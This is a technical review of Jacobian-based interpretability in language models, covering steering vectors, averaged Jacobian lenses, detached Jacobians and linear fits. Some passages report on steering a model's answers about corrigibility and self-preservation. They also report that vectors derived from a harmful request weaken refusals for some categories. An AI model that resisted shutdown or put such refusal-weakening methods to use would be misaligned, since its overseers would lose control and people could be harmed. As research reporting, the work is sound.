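Vectors from a single prompt worked on other prompts of the same general form. They did not help with word problems, and on the hard ones accuracy fell by 11 and 25 percentage points. The post suggests that the steering strength, which was tuned for the first kind of task, may have caused these losses. The model could already multiply correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, so the vectors probably help it handle the unusual format rather than improve its arithmetic.

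A larger experiment on Qwen3-14B concerned corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Twelve steering vectors were derived from the Jacobian between layers 7 and 32, computed on a single prompt. They were tested on 60 prompts from the same dataset and 60 from a second dataset about self-preservation. The best vector changed the model's answers on both datasets, though less on the second. It performed about as well as a vector from MELBO, which searches for steering vectors by nonlinear optimisation and takes more computation.

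The transfer was far from complete. Steering shifted the median preference between the two answers, but on many prompts the model still preferred the answer it was being steered away from, and strong steering often left it without a clear answer. The post also chose the best of the 12 vectors by its effect on the evaluation prompts, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. The chosen vector ranked ninth, and in the arithmetic experiment some vectors failed even though they ranked higher than the successful ones. The directions that a Jacobian amplifies most are therefore not always the ones that change behaviour most usefully.

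Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, extend the tests on Qwen3-14B to seven evaluations of risky behaviour. Vectors from the Jacobian and from MELBO transferred between evaluations better than vectors from contrastive activation addition, a common method that subtracts a model's average activations on one set of prompts from those on an opposite set. In the model's sampled answers, MELBO did modestly better than the Jacobian method. Vectors from a single harmful request also weakened the model's refusals for some, but not all, categories of harmful request in another benchmark.

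*Power Steering* found that changing the target layer barely changed the top singular vector for one prompt in Qwen3-8B. The vectors from layer 14 to layer 19 and from layer 14 to layer 27 had a cosine of 0.96, as one would expect if the first few blocks after the source layer largely determine which input directions grow. Vectors from different source layers pointed in different directions even when they had the same effect on behaviour, so similar behaviour does not prove that singular vectors from different layers are similar.

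A vector from one prompt can steer the model as intended on another, even if the second prompt's Jacobian amplifies dozens of other directions more. Vectors from the summed Jacobians of 32 prompts steered Qwen3-14B about as well as those from one prompt. The prompts may share their leading directions, or different directions may lead to the same answer. Recomputing the leading directions at each of the 120 evaluation prompts would take about 1,800 passes for one pair of layers and would show how much of each prompt's response the original 12 vectors capture.

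## Evidence from Jacobians averaged over many prompts

Most of the evidence on averaged Jacobians comes from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Researchers who fit the lens twice, on separate sets of prompts, get almost the same matrix. The Jacobians for individual prompts could still differ almost completely, because averaging cancels whatever changes from prompt to prompt.

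### How the lens works

The lens computes one matrix for each layer ℓ by averaging token-pair Jacobians from that layer to a layer near the end of the network. In each pair, the output position is the same as the input position or later. The average is over both positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens.

The lens reads an intermediate vector by multiplying it by the averaged Jacobian, then applying the model's final normalisation and the unembedding. The unembedding is the matrix that turns the last residual vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later.

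Each Jacobian in the average spans many blocks, and small differences in each block's map can add up across them. Large variation between lens Jacobians would therefore not prove that any single block varies much.

A 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs of positions in which the second is not earlier than the first. Only 128 of these pair a token with itself, but their Jacobians contain the identity matrix from the skip connections, which never cancels under averaging.

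Hernandez and colleagues had already averaged Jacobians in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), working on one relation at a time, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they computed the Jacobian from the model's vector for the subject to its vector for the answer, averaged it over a few examples, and added a constant vector. The resulting linear map predicted the model's answers for new subjects well for some relations and poorly for others. Because the prompts for one relation closely resemble each other, this is evidence of stability within a narrow context, whereas the lens pools text of every kind.

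### What the average needs

Gurnee and colleagues compared their Jacobian lens with two older lenses. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to the intermediate vector, which amounts to replacing the averaged Jacobian with the identity. The tuned lens fits a linear map and a constant to the model's final output. The Jacobian lens did better than both with as few as 10 prompts, and more prompts improved it only modestly.

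Ten prompts of 128 tokens supply 82,560 token-pair Jacobians, so this result does not show that a few Jacobians are enough. A readout can also succeed with a rough matrix, since it only has to rank the right word near the top.

The choice of text used to fit the lens seems to matter little for such uses. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) builds a score on lens readouts and recomputes it with lenses fitted to different collections of text. The rankings from these lenses correlated at 0.964 to 0.990. Cutting the lens to between 64 and 512 directions gave correlations of 0.903 to 0.991.

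*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian between each pair of token positions in Qwen3-8B. It found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total, increasingly so in later layers. The large Jacobians link a token to itself or a near neighbour, or involve a few positions that affect, or are affected by, many others.

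They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs, using 200 examples, and tested it on six kinds of task. The concept score in the table counts the layer and position combinations where a known intermediate concept is among the lens's top ten tokens. The next-token score counts the consecutive layers, counting back from the last layer, that rank the correct next token first.

| Pairs in the average | Concept score | Next-token score |
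|---|---|---|
| all | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| largest 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| largest 10% | 22.0 | 1.00 |
| largest 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| each token with itself only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| all except each token with itself | 15.0 | 0.63 |

Most pairs can be left out of the average without harm, and the pairs that link each token to itself work almost as well alone as the full average. Some of the lens's success therefore comes from a part of the Jacobian that includes the identity. By contrast, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, notes that versions of the lens restricted to a single position beat the logit lens only mildly in the original tests, and attributes the rest of the lens's advantage to later positions. The two comparisons use different models and scores, so they need not conflict.

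Gurnee and colleagues also report that the individual Jacobians have heavy-tailed sizes, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest and can dominate a mean. They therefore compared the mean of each matrix entry with its median. They also tried freezing the attention weights before differentiating, which removes the path through the attention scores and keeps the path through the values. These tests show how much the readout depends on the way the Jacobians are computed and averaged, but they do not compare Jacobians between prompts.

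### How 5% becomes 96%

The shared-energy ratio measures how much of a typical Jacobian is common to all inputs. Let R be the Jacobian with the identity removed, and let ⟨R, R′⟩ be the inner product of two such matrices, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For two prompts drawn independently,

ρ = (average of ⟨R, R′⟩) / (average of ‖R‖_F²)

The numerator equals the squared size of the true mean Jacobian. ρ is 1 if R is the same on every prompt, and 0 if the Jacobians are unrelated or cancel out.

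Write each R as the true mean plus a deviation. The mean holds a share ρ of the average energy and the deviations hold 1 − ρ. Averaging n independent Jacobians leaves the mean unchanged and divides the energy of the deviations by n. Two averages from separate sets of n prompts therefore have a correlation, in the sense of a cosine between the flattened matrices, of about

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

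If the correlation between two single Jacobians is ρ = 0.05, the formula gives a correlation of 25/25.95, or 0.96, between two means of 500 Jacobians each. The means are nearly identical even though 95% of each Jacobian's energy is specific to its prompt.

| Shared-energy ratio | Two single Jacobians | Means of 10 | Means of 125 | Means of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
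| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Researchers who design tests call this the Spearman–Brown formula. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text changes models' answers, uses the version for n = 2 to estimate the reliability of a full set of trials from the correlation between its halves. A correlation of 0.73 gives an estimated reliability of 0.84 for the full set. *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines the reliability of a single measurement as τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of the real differences and σ² is the variance of the noise. The shared-energy ratio has the same form, but its noise term includes everything the model does differently in different contexts.

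### What the replications imply

The largest published replication uses Inkling, an open model with about 950 billion parameters, 66 layers and d = 6,144. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* splits 250 Wikipedia passages into two halves of 125 and fits the lens separately on each. The median similarity between the two fits, compared layer by layer, was 0.997.

That number is a centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of vectors for the same items, such as the vectors that two lenses assign to the tokens of a vocabulary. For each set, it tabulates the similarity of every pair of items, and then it measures how well the two tables agree. With the centred vectors as the rows of X and Y, the usual linear version is

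CKA = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

CKA ignores any rotation or reflection of a whole set of vectors. If one lens were the identity and the other its negative, their CKA would be 1, although they map every vector in opposite directions. CKA also gives most weight to the directions along which the vectors vary most. A value of 0.997 is therefore good evidence that 125 prompts are enough to determine the geometry of the average, but it cannot be converted into a value of ρ.

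*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a replication that allows a rough conversion, covers 24 checkpoints with 25 documents each. It multiplies the transpose of the averaged Jacobian at layer 20 by the same 32 random vectors at every checkpoint. At one checkpoint, results from two separate samples of 25 prompts agreed at 0.987.

Solving the formula above for ρ, with n = 25, gives about 0.75. This ratio is for whole-prompt averages, each of which covers up to 123 source positions. The ratio for a single position would be only about 0.02 if the Jacobians within a prompt varied independently, and 0.75 if they were all equal. It probably lies between the two, because positions in one passage share a topic and much of their preceding text, but we can't tell where from the published number. The Jacobian at a single source position also combines effects on many later positions, so the ratio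 for individual token pairs could be even lower.

The same replication shows how much the identity can inflate the similarity between lenses. The untrained model's lens had a cosine of 0.509 with the fully trained model's lens, but only 0.008 after the identity was subtracted. It is unclear from the documentation whether the 0.987 includes the identity. If it does, and if the identity accounts for about a quarter of the energy, as the 0.509 suggests, removing it lowers the whole-prompt ratio only slightly, to about 0.7.

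An incorrect Jacobian can also have a high cosine with the correct one. While checking the code against a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B, the developer recorded each block's input, whereas the published lens used the output. This produced the neighbouring layer's Jacobian, which still had a cosine of 0.96 with the published lens. Correcting the code raised the cosine to 0.998.

*Anthropic's J-Lens*, a blog post, describes a third replication, which tested how quickly the average converges on GPT-2 medium. The difference between lenses fitted on separate halves of the data shrank as 1/√n, and it was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20.

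This rate depends on ρ. For independent prompts, the relative error of an average of n Jacobians is about c/√n, where c² = (1 − ρ)/ρ. An error four times as large means (1 − ρ)/ρ is 16 times as large. If ρ were 0.5 for whole prompts at layer 20, it would be about 0.06 at layer 4. The post does not give c for either layer, so we can only compare ρ between them.

The result suggests that Jacobians from early layers depend more on context, but they also span 16 more blocks. A fairer comparison would keep the number of blocks fixed.

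### Failure on GPT-2

In a separate replication on GPT-2, the lens predicted the model's next token worse than the logit lens at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. It also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, even though the method averages over later positions. Increasing the sample from 30 sequences to 150 hardly changed the result for GPT-2 small.

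With every position included, the correct token's median rank in the small model, averaged over the early layers, was 8,320. Excluding the first 16 positions improved it to 1,937, and excluding the first 32 improved it to 408. Early positions, which include attention sinks, had evidently distorted the average, but removing them did not change which lens performed best.

Outlier dimensions explain an apparent success in the same experiment. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the lens's entries, the reduced lens beat the logit lens at seven of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, all common fillers such as commas. The remaining entries belonged to two coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream that are known for their extreme values. The reduced lens scored well because the test measured average rank, which can be good when a lens predicts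 common tokens regardless of context.

*Anthropic's J-Lens* reached a similar conclusion for GPT-2 medium. It found that the strongest directions of the averaged Jacobian had about ten times the gain of the skip connection and were associated more with grammar and punctuation than with content. Adding a multiple of the identity to the averaged Jacobian improved its next-token predictions at every layer. At layer 12, the modified matrix scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

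Averaging Jacobians over many prompts does not remove coordinates that respond strongly on every prompt, so a few such coordinates may account for the mean's dominant directions. Comparisons between two fits therefore also need a control that removes these coordinates.

### The rank of the average

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens's token vectors have low rank in the early layers. This could be because the individual Jacobians have low rank or because they partly cancel when averaged. The vectors also include the unembedding, so their rank is not exactly that of the averaged Jacobian.

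In GPT-2 medium, the averaged Jacobian was far from low rank. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports that holding 90% of the spectrum's variance took between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 directions, depending on the layer. Part of this long tail may be sampling error, because the average used only about 100 prompts and deviations that have not yet cancelled spread over many directions. Plotting the number of directions needed for 90% of the variance against the number of prompts would show whether the tail is still shrinking.

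Besides comparing the spectrum of the average with those of its members, Ostrow and colleagues measured the distance between the leading subspaces of every pair of Jacobians in each of their four models, separately for input and output directions. Their distance D converts directly into subspace overlap:

D² = 2k(1 − overlap)

For k = 100, a distance of 10 would mean an overlap of 0.5. A study of stability across prompts needs these distances, but Ostrow and colleagues used them to draw two-dimensional maps and give no average overlap. The identity term would not inflate that average, because the Jacobians link each token to the next one.

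### What the average approximates

Yan and colleagues interpret the averaged Jacobian as the best linear predictor of the model's later states. This interpretation is exact by Stein's lemma if the intermediate vectors are Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object that real residual vectors are far from Gaussian because a few of their coordinates are very large.

For f(x) = x³, whose derivative is 3x², the distribution of x determines whether the average derivative matches the slope of the best-fitting line. If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, both are 3. If x instead lies very close to either 1 or −1, with equal probability, the average derivative is still about 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1 because x³ is close to x at both points.

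Even in the Gaussian case, agreement between the two slopes is not evidence of stability. The derivative is 0 at x = 0 and 12 at x = 2, and its shared-energy ratio is only 1/3. An averaged Jacobian can be the best single linear map for a whole body of text and still approximate the model poorly near most inputs.

### Coherence by direction

The shared-energy ratio summarises the whole matrix, so it can hide a few stable directions among many unstable ones. Ostrow and colleagues' context coherence, described earlier, applies to one input direction at a time, but they measured it only in small artificial systems, where they could set the right answer in advance.

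The task generates tokens from three hidden variables, each with two possible states. A separate key, visible in the preceding token, determines whether a variable appears flipped. The first variable is never flipped, the second is flipped an eighth of the time, and the third is flipped half the time. For an ideal predictor, their coherences are 1, 0.75 and 0, respectively. The third variable matters as much to prediction as the others, but its effect reverses half the time and so averages to zero.

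In a two-layer transformer trained on this task, the variables' coherence followed the predicted order. The differences were smaller than in the ideal predictor, and the variable that should have scored 0 scored much higher. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may favour processing that does not depend on context, but results from one small model on one task cannot establish this for language models.

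For image models, *JLD* (2026), a measure of how different two images look, keeps such directions by using the pooled average of JᵀJ described earlier, over images and positions. The 65th eigenvalue of this average was 3% of the first, which suggests a fairly small set of sensitive directions across the sample.

Computing both averages for a language model, with the identity removed, would give the coherence of every direction at once. For a unit vector v, the ratio

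‖R̄v‖² / (vᵀMv), with R̄ the mean of R and M the mean of RᵀR,

is the share of the squared response to v that is common to all prompts. Dividing the sum of the squared entries of R̄ by the trace of M gives ρ for the whole matrix.

### Estimating the ratio without bias

With a finite sample, that last ratio is too high, because averaging n Jacobians doesn't fully cancel their deviations from the true mean. Its expected value is about ρ + (1 − ρ)/n, where ρ is the true ratio. If ρ = 0.05 and n = 10, this is 0.145, nearly three times the true value.

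The remedy is to use only pairs of different prompts. For Jacobians R₁ to Rₙ, one from each prompt, the average inner product over such pairs is

(‖ΣRᵢ‖_F² − Σ‖Rᵢ‖_F²) / (n(n − 1))

This is an unbiased estimate of the numerator of ρ, and the average of ‖Rᵢ‖_F² is an unbiased estimate of the denominator. Their quotient has a small bias, which shrinks as n grows. If q is the uncorrected ratio, the corrected ratio is (nq − 1)/(n − 1). In the example, the corrected ratio is (1.45 − 1)/9 = 0.05.

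When each prompt supplies several Jacobians, the numerator should still exclude pairs from the same prompt, because they share text. Replacing each Rᵢ in the numerator with that prompt's mean does this. The denominator must still use the average squared size of the individual Jacobians, because otherwise the result describes whole-prompt averages, as in the OLMo calculation.

The calculation can use random probes instead of full matrices, because the average of (Rz)·(R′z) over the same kind of probe z as before equals ⟨R, R′⟩. Applying the same 30 probes to 1,000 prompts takes 30,000 JVPs, while computing the exact matrices at d = 4,096 takes about 4.1 million VJPs.

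ρ can be low even when the Jacobians share the same singular directions, if their norms are heavy-tailed. Suppose each prompt's Jacobian is the same matrix W multiplied by a factor, which is 1 on 99% of prompts and 100 on the rest. Then ρ is only about 0.04. Scaling each Jacobian to unit norm before comparing them gives an average cosine of 1, which shows that they differ only in scale. Reporting both ρ and this average cosine separates changes in strength from changes in direction.

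None of these lens studies reports the shared-energy ratio for individual Jacobians. Ostrow and colleagues come closest. Their theory uses the expected inner product between contexts, and their 768 matrices per model would be enough to estimate it.

---

*This note is for the editor, not for print. The researcher asked you to confirm that the transformer-circuits page (S7) may be used, because the tool blocked the paper with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere. I saw no confirmation, so I did not use that page. I took statements about the original lens paper from your brief and from other sources' descriptions, so the section lacks the results of the mean/median and frozen-attention tests and the figures for low rank in early layers. I wrote the account of Hernandez and colleagues from general knowledge, and it needs checking against their paper.*

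## Evidence from substitutes for the true Jacobian

Averaged Jacobians are computed from true derivatives, but some researchers replace the derivative with a different matrix that either reproduces a model's output at one input or fits its outputs at many. These substitutes can be easier to interpret, but their effective rank may differ greatly from the Jacobian's. Few researchers have used them to test whether the same directions dominate on different prompts.

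### Freezing the input-dependent factors

In most current transformers, normalisation, attention and the gated MLP all have the form f(x) = A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* uses this form to define a detached Jacobian. The method runs the model as usual, holds A at the value it took on that input, and differentiates only the remaining x. The result is A(x), so multiplying it by the input gives exactly f(x).

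The product rule shows what this leaves out. For a small step v, the true Jacobian gives

Jv = A(x)v + (D_vA)x

where D_vA is the rate at which A changes as x moves along v. The detached Jacobian keeps only the first term. For f(x) = x², A(x) is x, so at x = 3 the detached derivative is 3, which reproduces the output as 3 × 3 = 9. The true derivative is 6.

The table applies this to each component, using the notation from the earlier derivations. V holds an attention head's value and output weights, and C_i is the covariance of the attended vectors. Each MLP unit writes along b_i and reads along c_i and e_i.

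| Component | True Jacobian | Detached Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | (√d/‖h‖)(I − ĥĥᵀ) | (√d/‖h‖)I |
| Attention head, a token's effect on itself | p_iiV + p_iiV(x_i − m_i)(Sᵀx_i)ᵀ + VC_iSᵀ | p_iiV |
| Gated MLP | Σ b_i(φ(g_i)c_i + φ′(g_i)a_i e_i)ᵀ | Σ φ(g_i)b_i c_iᵀ |

The detached Jacobian therefore omits the score path and any changes in the MLP's gates. With SiLU, a unit whose gate input is 0 adds nothing to the detached matrix, because φ(0) = 0, but it adds ½a_i b_i e_iᵀ to the true Jacobian.

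The true Jacobian and the detached matrix differ most clearly in how they act on the input x itself. Let b(x) be the output of a pre-norm MLP, including its normalisation. Normalisation cancels any change along x, so the true branch Jacobian R maps x to zero, while the detached matrix maps x to the whole output b(x). Attention behaves similarly, except that each token's detached matrix gives only that token's contribution to the output.

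The method comes from image-denoising networks with ReLU units and no bias terms. In those networks the second term is zero, because a small enough step does not change which units are active, so the two Jacobians are equal. In a transformer, the detached matrix shows how the actual input adds up to the actual output, given the gates and attention weights the model computed, whereas the true Jacobian shows how the output would change if the input changed.

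### What exact reproduction proves

For models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters, the detached Jacobians reproduced the predicted output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. In an earlier version of the work, Golden tested models as large as a compressed Llama 3.3 70B and found errors of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit. Multiplying the true Jacobian by the input gave a result far from the output, as one would expect from a matrix that describes how the output changes with the input.

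This accuracy confirms that the code is right, but it says little about the matrix, because many matrices reproduce the same output. The earlier function f(x, y) = (4xy, 1.5(y² − x²)) has the output (4, 0) at (1, 1). All of these matrices map (1, 1) to (4, 0):

- rows (4, 0) and (−1.5, 1.5), from freezing y in the product 4xy and one factor in each square;
- rows (0, 4) and (−1.5, 1.5), from freezing x in the product instead;
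- rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), which have rank one.

The first two have a stable rank of 1.10, the third 1, and the true Jacobian 1.56. We have a similar choice in a gated MLP. SiLU(g) is g times sigmoid(g), so we could freeze the sigmoid and a_i, and differentiate the gate's input g_i instead. The matrix is then Σ sigmoid(g_i)a_i b_i e_iᵀ, which gives the same output but responds to the input along e_i rather than c_i. Reproducing the output exactly fixes the matrix's response to one direction out of d, and the choice of what to freeze determines the rest.

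### The detached Jacobian's low rank

The whole-network detached Jacobian for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B across 100 short phrases. The choice of measure hardly matters at such values. With a stable rank of 1.06 and d = 3,072, the top direction holds 94% of the energy, and the entropy rank on squared singular values cannot exceed about 2.

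Requiring the matrices to reproduce the output exactly may contribute to this result. If one token's matrix has to map a short embedding x to a long output y, its largest singular value must be at least ‖y‖/‖x‖, however the model responds to other directions. With several tokens, the matrices' contributions only have to add up to y. The true Jacobian does not have to reproduce y in either case.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier finding that the output vectors translate into next-word candidates and some input vectors into words of the prompt. The rank-one matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² would show this pattern for any model, since y translates into the predicted word and x into the input word. The weaker directions are more informative. For the phrase "Will break", the translations of the second output vector included "confidentiality" and "promises" in Llama, and "ties" and "neck" in Qwen.

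*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* also measures the stable rank across the layers of Llama 3.2 3B. The stable rank of the cumulative map from the embeddings to each layer falls steadily with depth, but the stable rank for individual layers has a large peak near the end.

Fernando and Guitchounts cite this work and three other approximate methods as independent evidence that effective dimension decreases with depth. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the detached and true Jacobians share the matrices V, W_up and W_down and so are not independent measurements of the model. Both cumulative results also concern products of many matrices, and the spectrum of such a product tends to become steep even when the matrices are random.

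A steering experiment gives more direct evidence that the map depends on context. Golden computed a detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued the prompt by writing about the Golden Gate Bridge. The steering worked because the detached map differs between the two prompts. If it were the same, the product would have been the second prompt's own activation, and mixing it in would have changed nothing. Golden gives only three examples, from three models, and they concern the map from the embeddings through many layers, not a single block.

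### One matrix fitted to many inputs

Regression takes the opposite approach. It records a layer's inputs and outputs for many tokens and finds the single matrix that best predicts the outputs. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, drew wide attention to such fits. They centre the inputs X and outputs Y, scale each to a total squared size of 1, and define

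linearity score = 1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖_F²

In every language model tested, a linear map between consecutive layers had an R² (the share of output variance it explains) close to 0.99.

The skip connection accounts for much of this. Suppose a block adds an output one tenth the size of the stream and uncorrelated with it. Predicting that the stream stays unchanged leaves an error of 0.01/1.01, so the score is at least 0.99 whatever the block computes. Razzhigaev and colleagues note that block outputs are small, and that the score drops considerably when they subtract the skip connection. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the score, with and without the skip connection, to models that process both text and images.

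Without the skip connection, the fit varies widely. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports an R² of 0.17 for the first block of Mistral 7B, 0.58 for the sixteenth and 0.93 for the last. Salfati measured these values on the same 8,192 tokens used for the fit, only two for each of the 4,096 input coordinates. With so few tokens, a regression without a penalty on large coefficients would reach about 0.5 even on pure noise. Salfati's penalty lowers that figure by an unknown amount, so the middle values are hard to interpret.

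*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) studies only the MLPs and tests linear fits on held-out tokens. In GPT-2, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.996 with no steady trend over depth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function but showed a quite different pattern, so the architecture does not determine how linear an MLP is.

### Why regression follows the data

Let the inputs have variance λ_i along perpendicular directions q_i. If a matrix differs from the best-fitting one by D, its average squared error is larger by

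Σ λ_i‖Dq_i‖²

An error along a direction with variance 100 therefore counts 10,000 times as much as the same error along a direction with variance 0.01. The squared size of D, Σ‖Dq_i‖², and the usual comparison of Jacobians both weight all directions equally.

In GPT-2, Salfati found that two of the 768 directions held 90% of the residual stream's variance after block 3, so a regression could fit well while predicting little beyond those two. But the other directions also affect the model's predictions. When Salfati kept only the eight leading directions, which held about 95% of the variance, perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) rose from 47 to 3,441. Even with 256 directions and 99.9% of the variance, it was 145.

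The outputs are just as uneven. Whipp therefore reports the median R² over individual output coordinates and the rank, which is the number of directions a linear map needs to reach 90% of the full R². The table's last column gives the increase in perplexity when the fitted map replaces the MLP.

| MLP | R² | Median R² per coordinate | Rank | Perplexity increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, second block | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.1 |
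| Pythia-160m, first block | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 | 52 |
| llama-160m, first block | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 | 76 |

In GPT-2, a single output direction accounts for nearly all of the explained variance, and most coordinates are far from linear. The fits for the other two models cover many more directions, but replacing the block with them damages the model far more. A high R² therefore doesn't guarantee that a map is accurate in most directions or that it can replace the block.

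Attention also makes a regression differ from the true Jacobian, because a regression on one token's vector picks up the influence of tokens correlated with it. Suppose a head copies the previous token, whose vector is on average half the current token's. The regression gives the current token a coefficient of 0.5, but the true Jacobian with respect to that token is zero because changing it alone would have no effect.

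### The rank of a fitted map

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) use regression to measure effective rank. They pool the tokens of 2,000 Wikipedia sequences, take each layer's states after normalisation and before the skip connection, and fit one matrix T for each pair of consecutive layers. Because of where they take the states, T corresponds to neither J nor R. Its threshold rank, the number of singular values above a small fraction of the largest, was 740 in GPT-2's second layer, 323 in the fourth and 756 in the last. They interpret the dip as a stage where the model compresses information. They found similar dips in two other language models that predict the next token, but not in RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions.

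The dip also appears in entropy rank, which uses no cutoff. The reported entropies correspond to plain-value entropy ranks of about 646, 321 and 713 for the same three layers. The dip's depth is much less certain, because the measured rank depends on both the cutoff and the fitting method. In a test with 500 samples, the fourth layer's rank ranged from 64 to 507 depending on the cutoff. In another test, penalising large coefficients nearly doubled the rank, from 43.9 to 86.8, while the reconstruction error rose only from 0.0007 to 0.0011. Two maps can fit the data almost equally well and have very different spectra because they can differ in directions where the inputs barely vary.

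The dip may therefore reflect the activations rather than how the layers respond to changes. Either way, the rank recovers fully by the last layer instead of narrowing progressively, so CAST gives little support to the pattern for which Fernando and Guitchounts cite it.

CAST's measure of fit is also easy to misread. In GPT-2's last layer, the part of the output that the linear map leaves unexplained is 38.4% as long as the output itself. Variance depends on squared length, and the map accounts for about 85% of the output's squared length, not the roughly 62% found by subtracting 38.4% from 100%.

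### One matrix for every layer

Dynamic mode decomposition fits a single matrix to the whole sequence of layers, as if every layer applied the same linear step. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, apply it to DINOv2, a vision transformer that processes image patches as tokens. They average the states within each type of token, scale them to unit length, and fit a rank-10 matrix that maps each layer's average state to the next layer's.

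The eigenvalues lay just inside the unit circle and close to 1, so the fitted step changes the direction of the state only slightly. Skip connections make this likely whatever the blocks compute, and the scaling removes any growth in the state's length. The analyst normally chooses the rank in advance, so the rank of 10 is also not evidence of low-rank Jacobians. A few averaged paths also cannot determine how a block responds to directions they never take.

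Jacobs and colleagues separately found that the stable rank of the updates (the changes in the tokens' directions from one layer to the next) fell to about six in late layers. This rank measures how many directions the tokens move in. A block that added the same vector to every token would have updates of rank one, but its Jacobian would be the identity, which has full rank.

Their perturbation test comes closer to measuring a Jacobian. They added a small vector at one layer and measured the change in the final direction. For patch tokens, adding the vector at later layers had a weaker effect, but for the token that summarises the whole image, the effect became stronger in late layers. Sensitivity therefore depends on the type of token, although the test does not show whether the sensitive directions also differ.

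### What a global fit shows about context

If an MLP's Jacobian were the same at every input, the MLP would be a linear map plus a constant, and linear regression would fit it perfectly. Given enough data, a poor fit therefore proves that the Jacobian varies. Whipp found an R² of 0.22 for GPT-2's ninth MLP, which is strong evidence that its Jacobian varies. A poor fit is weaker evidence for a whole block, because other tokens can change the block's output at a given token even if the Jacobian with respect to that token is constant.

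A good linear fit does not prove that the Jacobian is stable across inputs, as the earlier example x + 0.01 sin(1000x) shows. A low average error over many tokens can also hide large errors on a few. Razzhigaev and colleagues found such rare, large errors in some layers of the language model OPT-1.3B.

Salfati's replacements show how much a good fit can depend on a block receiving its usual inputs. Replacing only the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map of rank 773 raised perplexity by 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, and R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over the sequence, because each replacement changed the inputs that later blocks received.

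Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles. The pattern of R² over depth correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with the one from Wikipedia. But Whipp fitted a separate regression to each text, so the result shows that the same MLPs are nearly linear on each text, not that the same matrix fits all three. Testing the Wikipedia matrix on the other two texts would show whether it fits them too, at least in the directions in which their activations vary.
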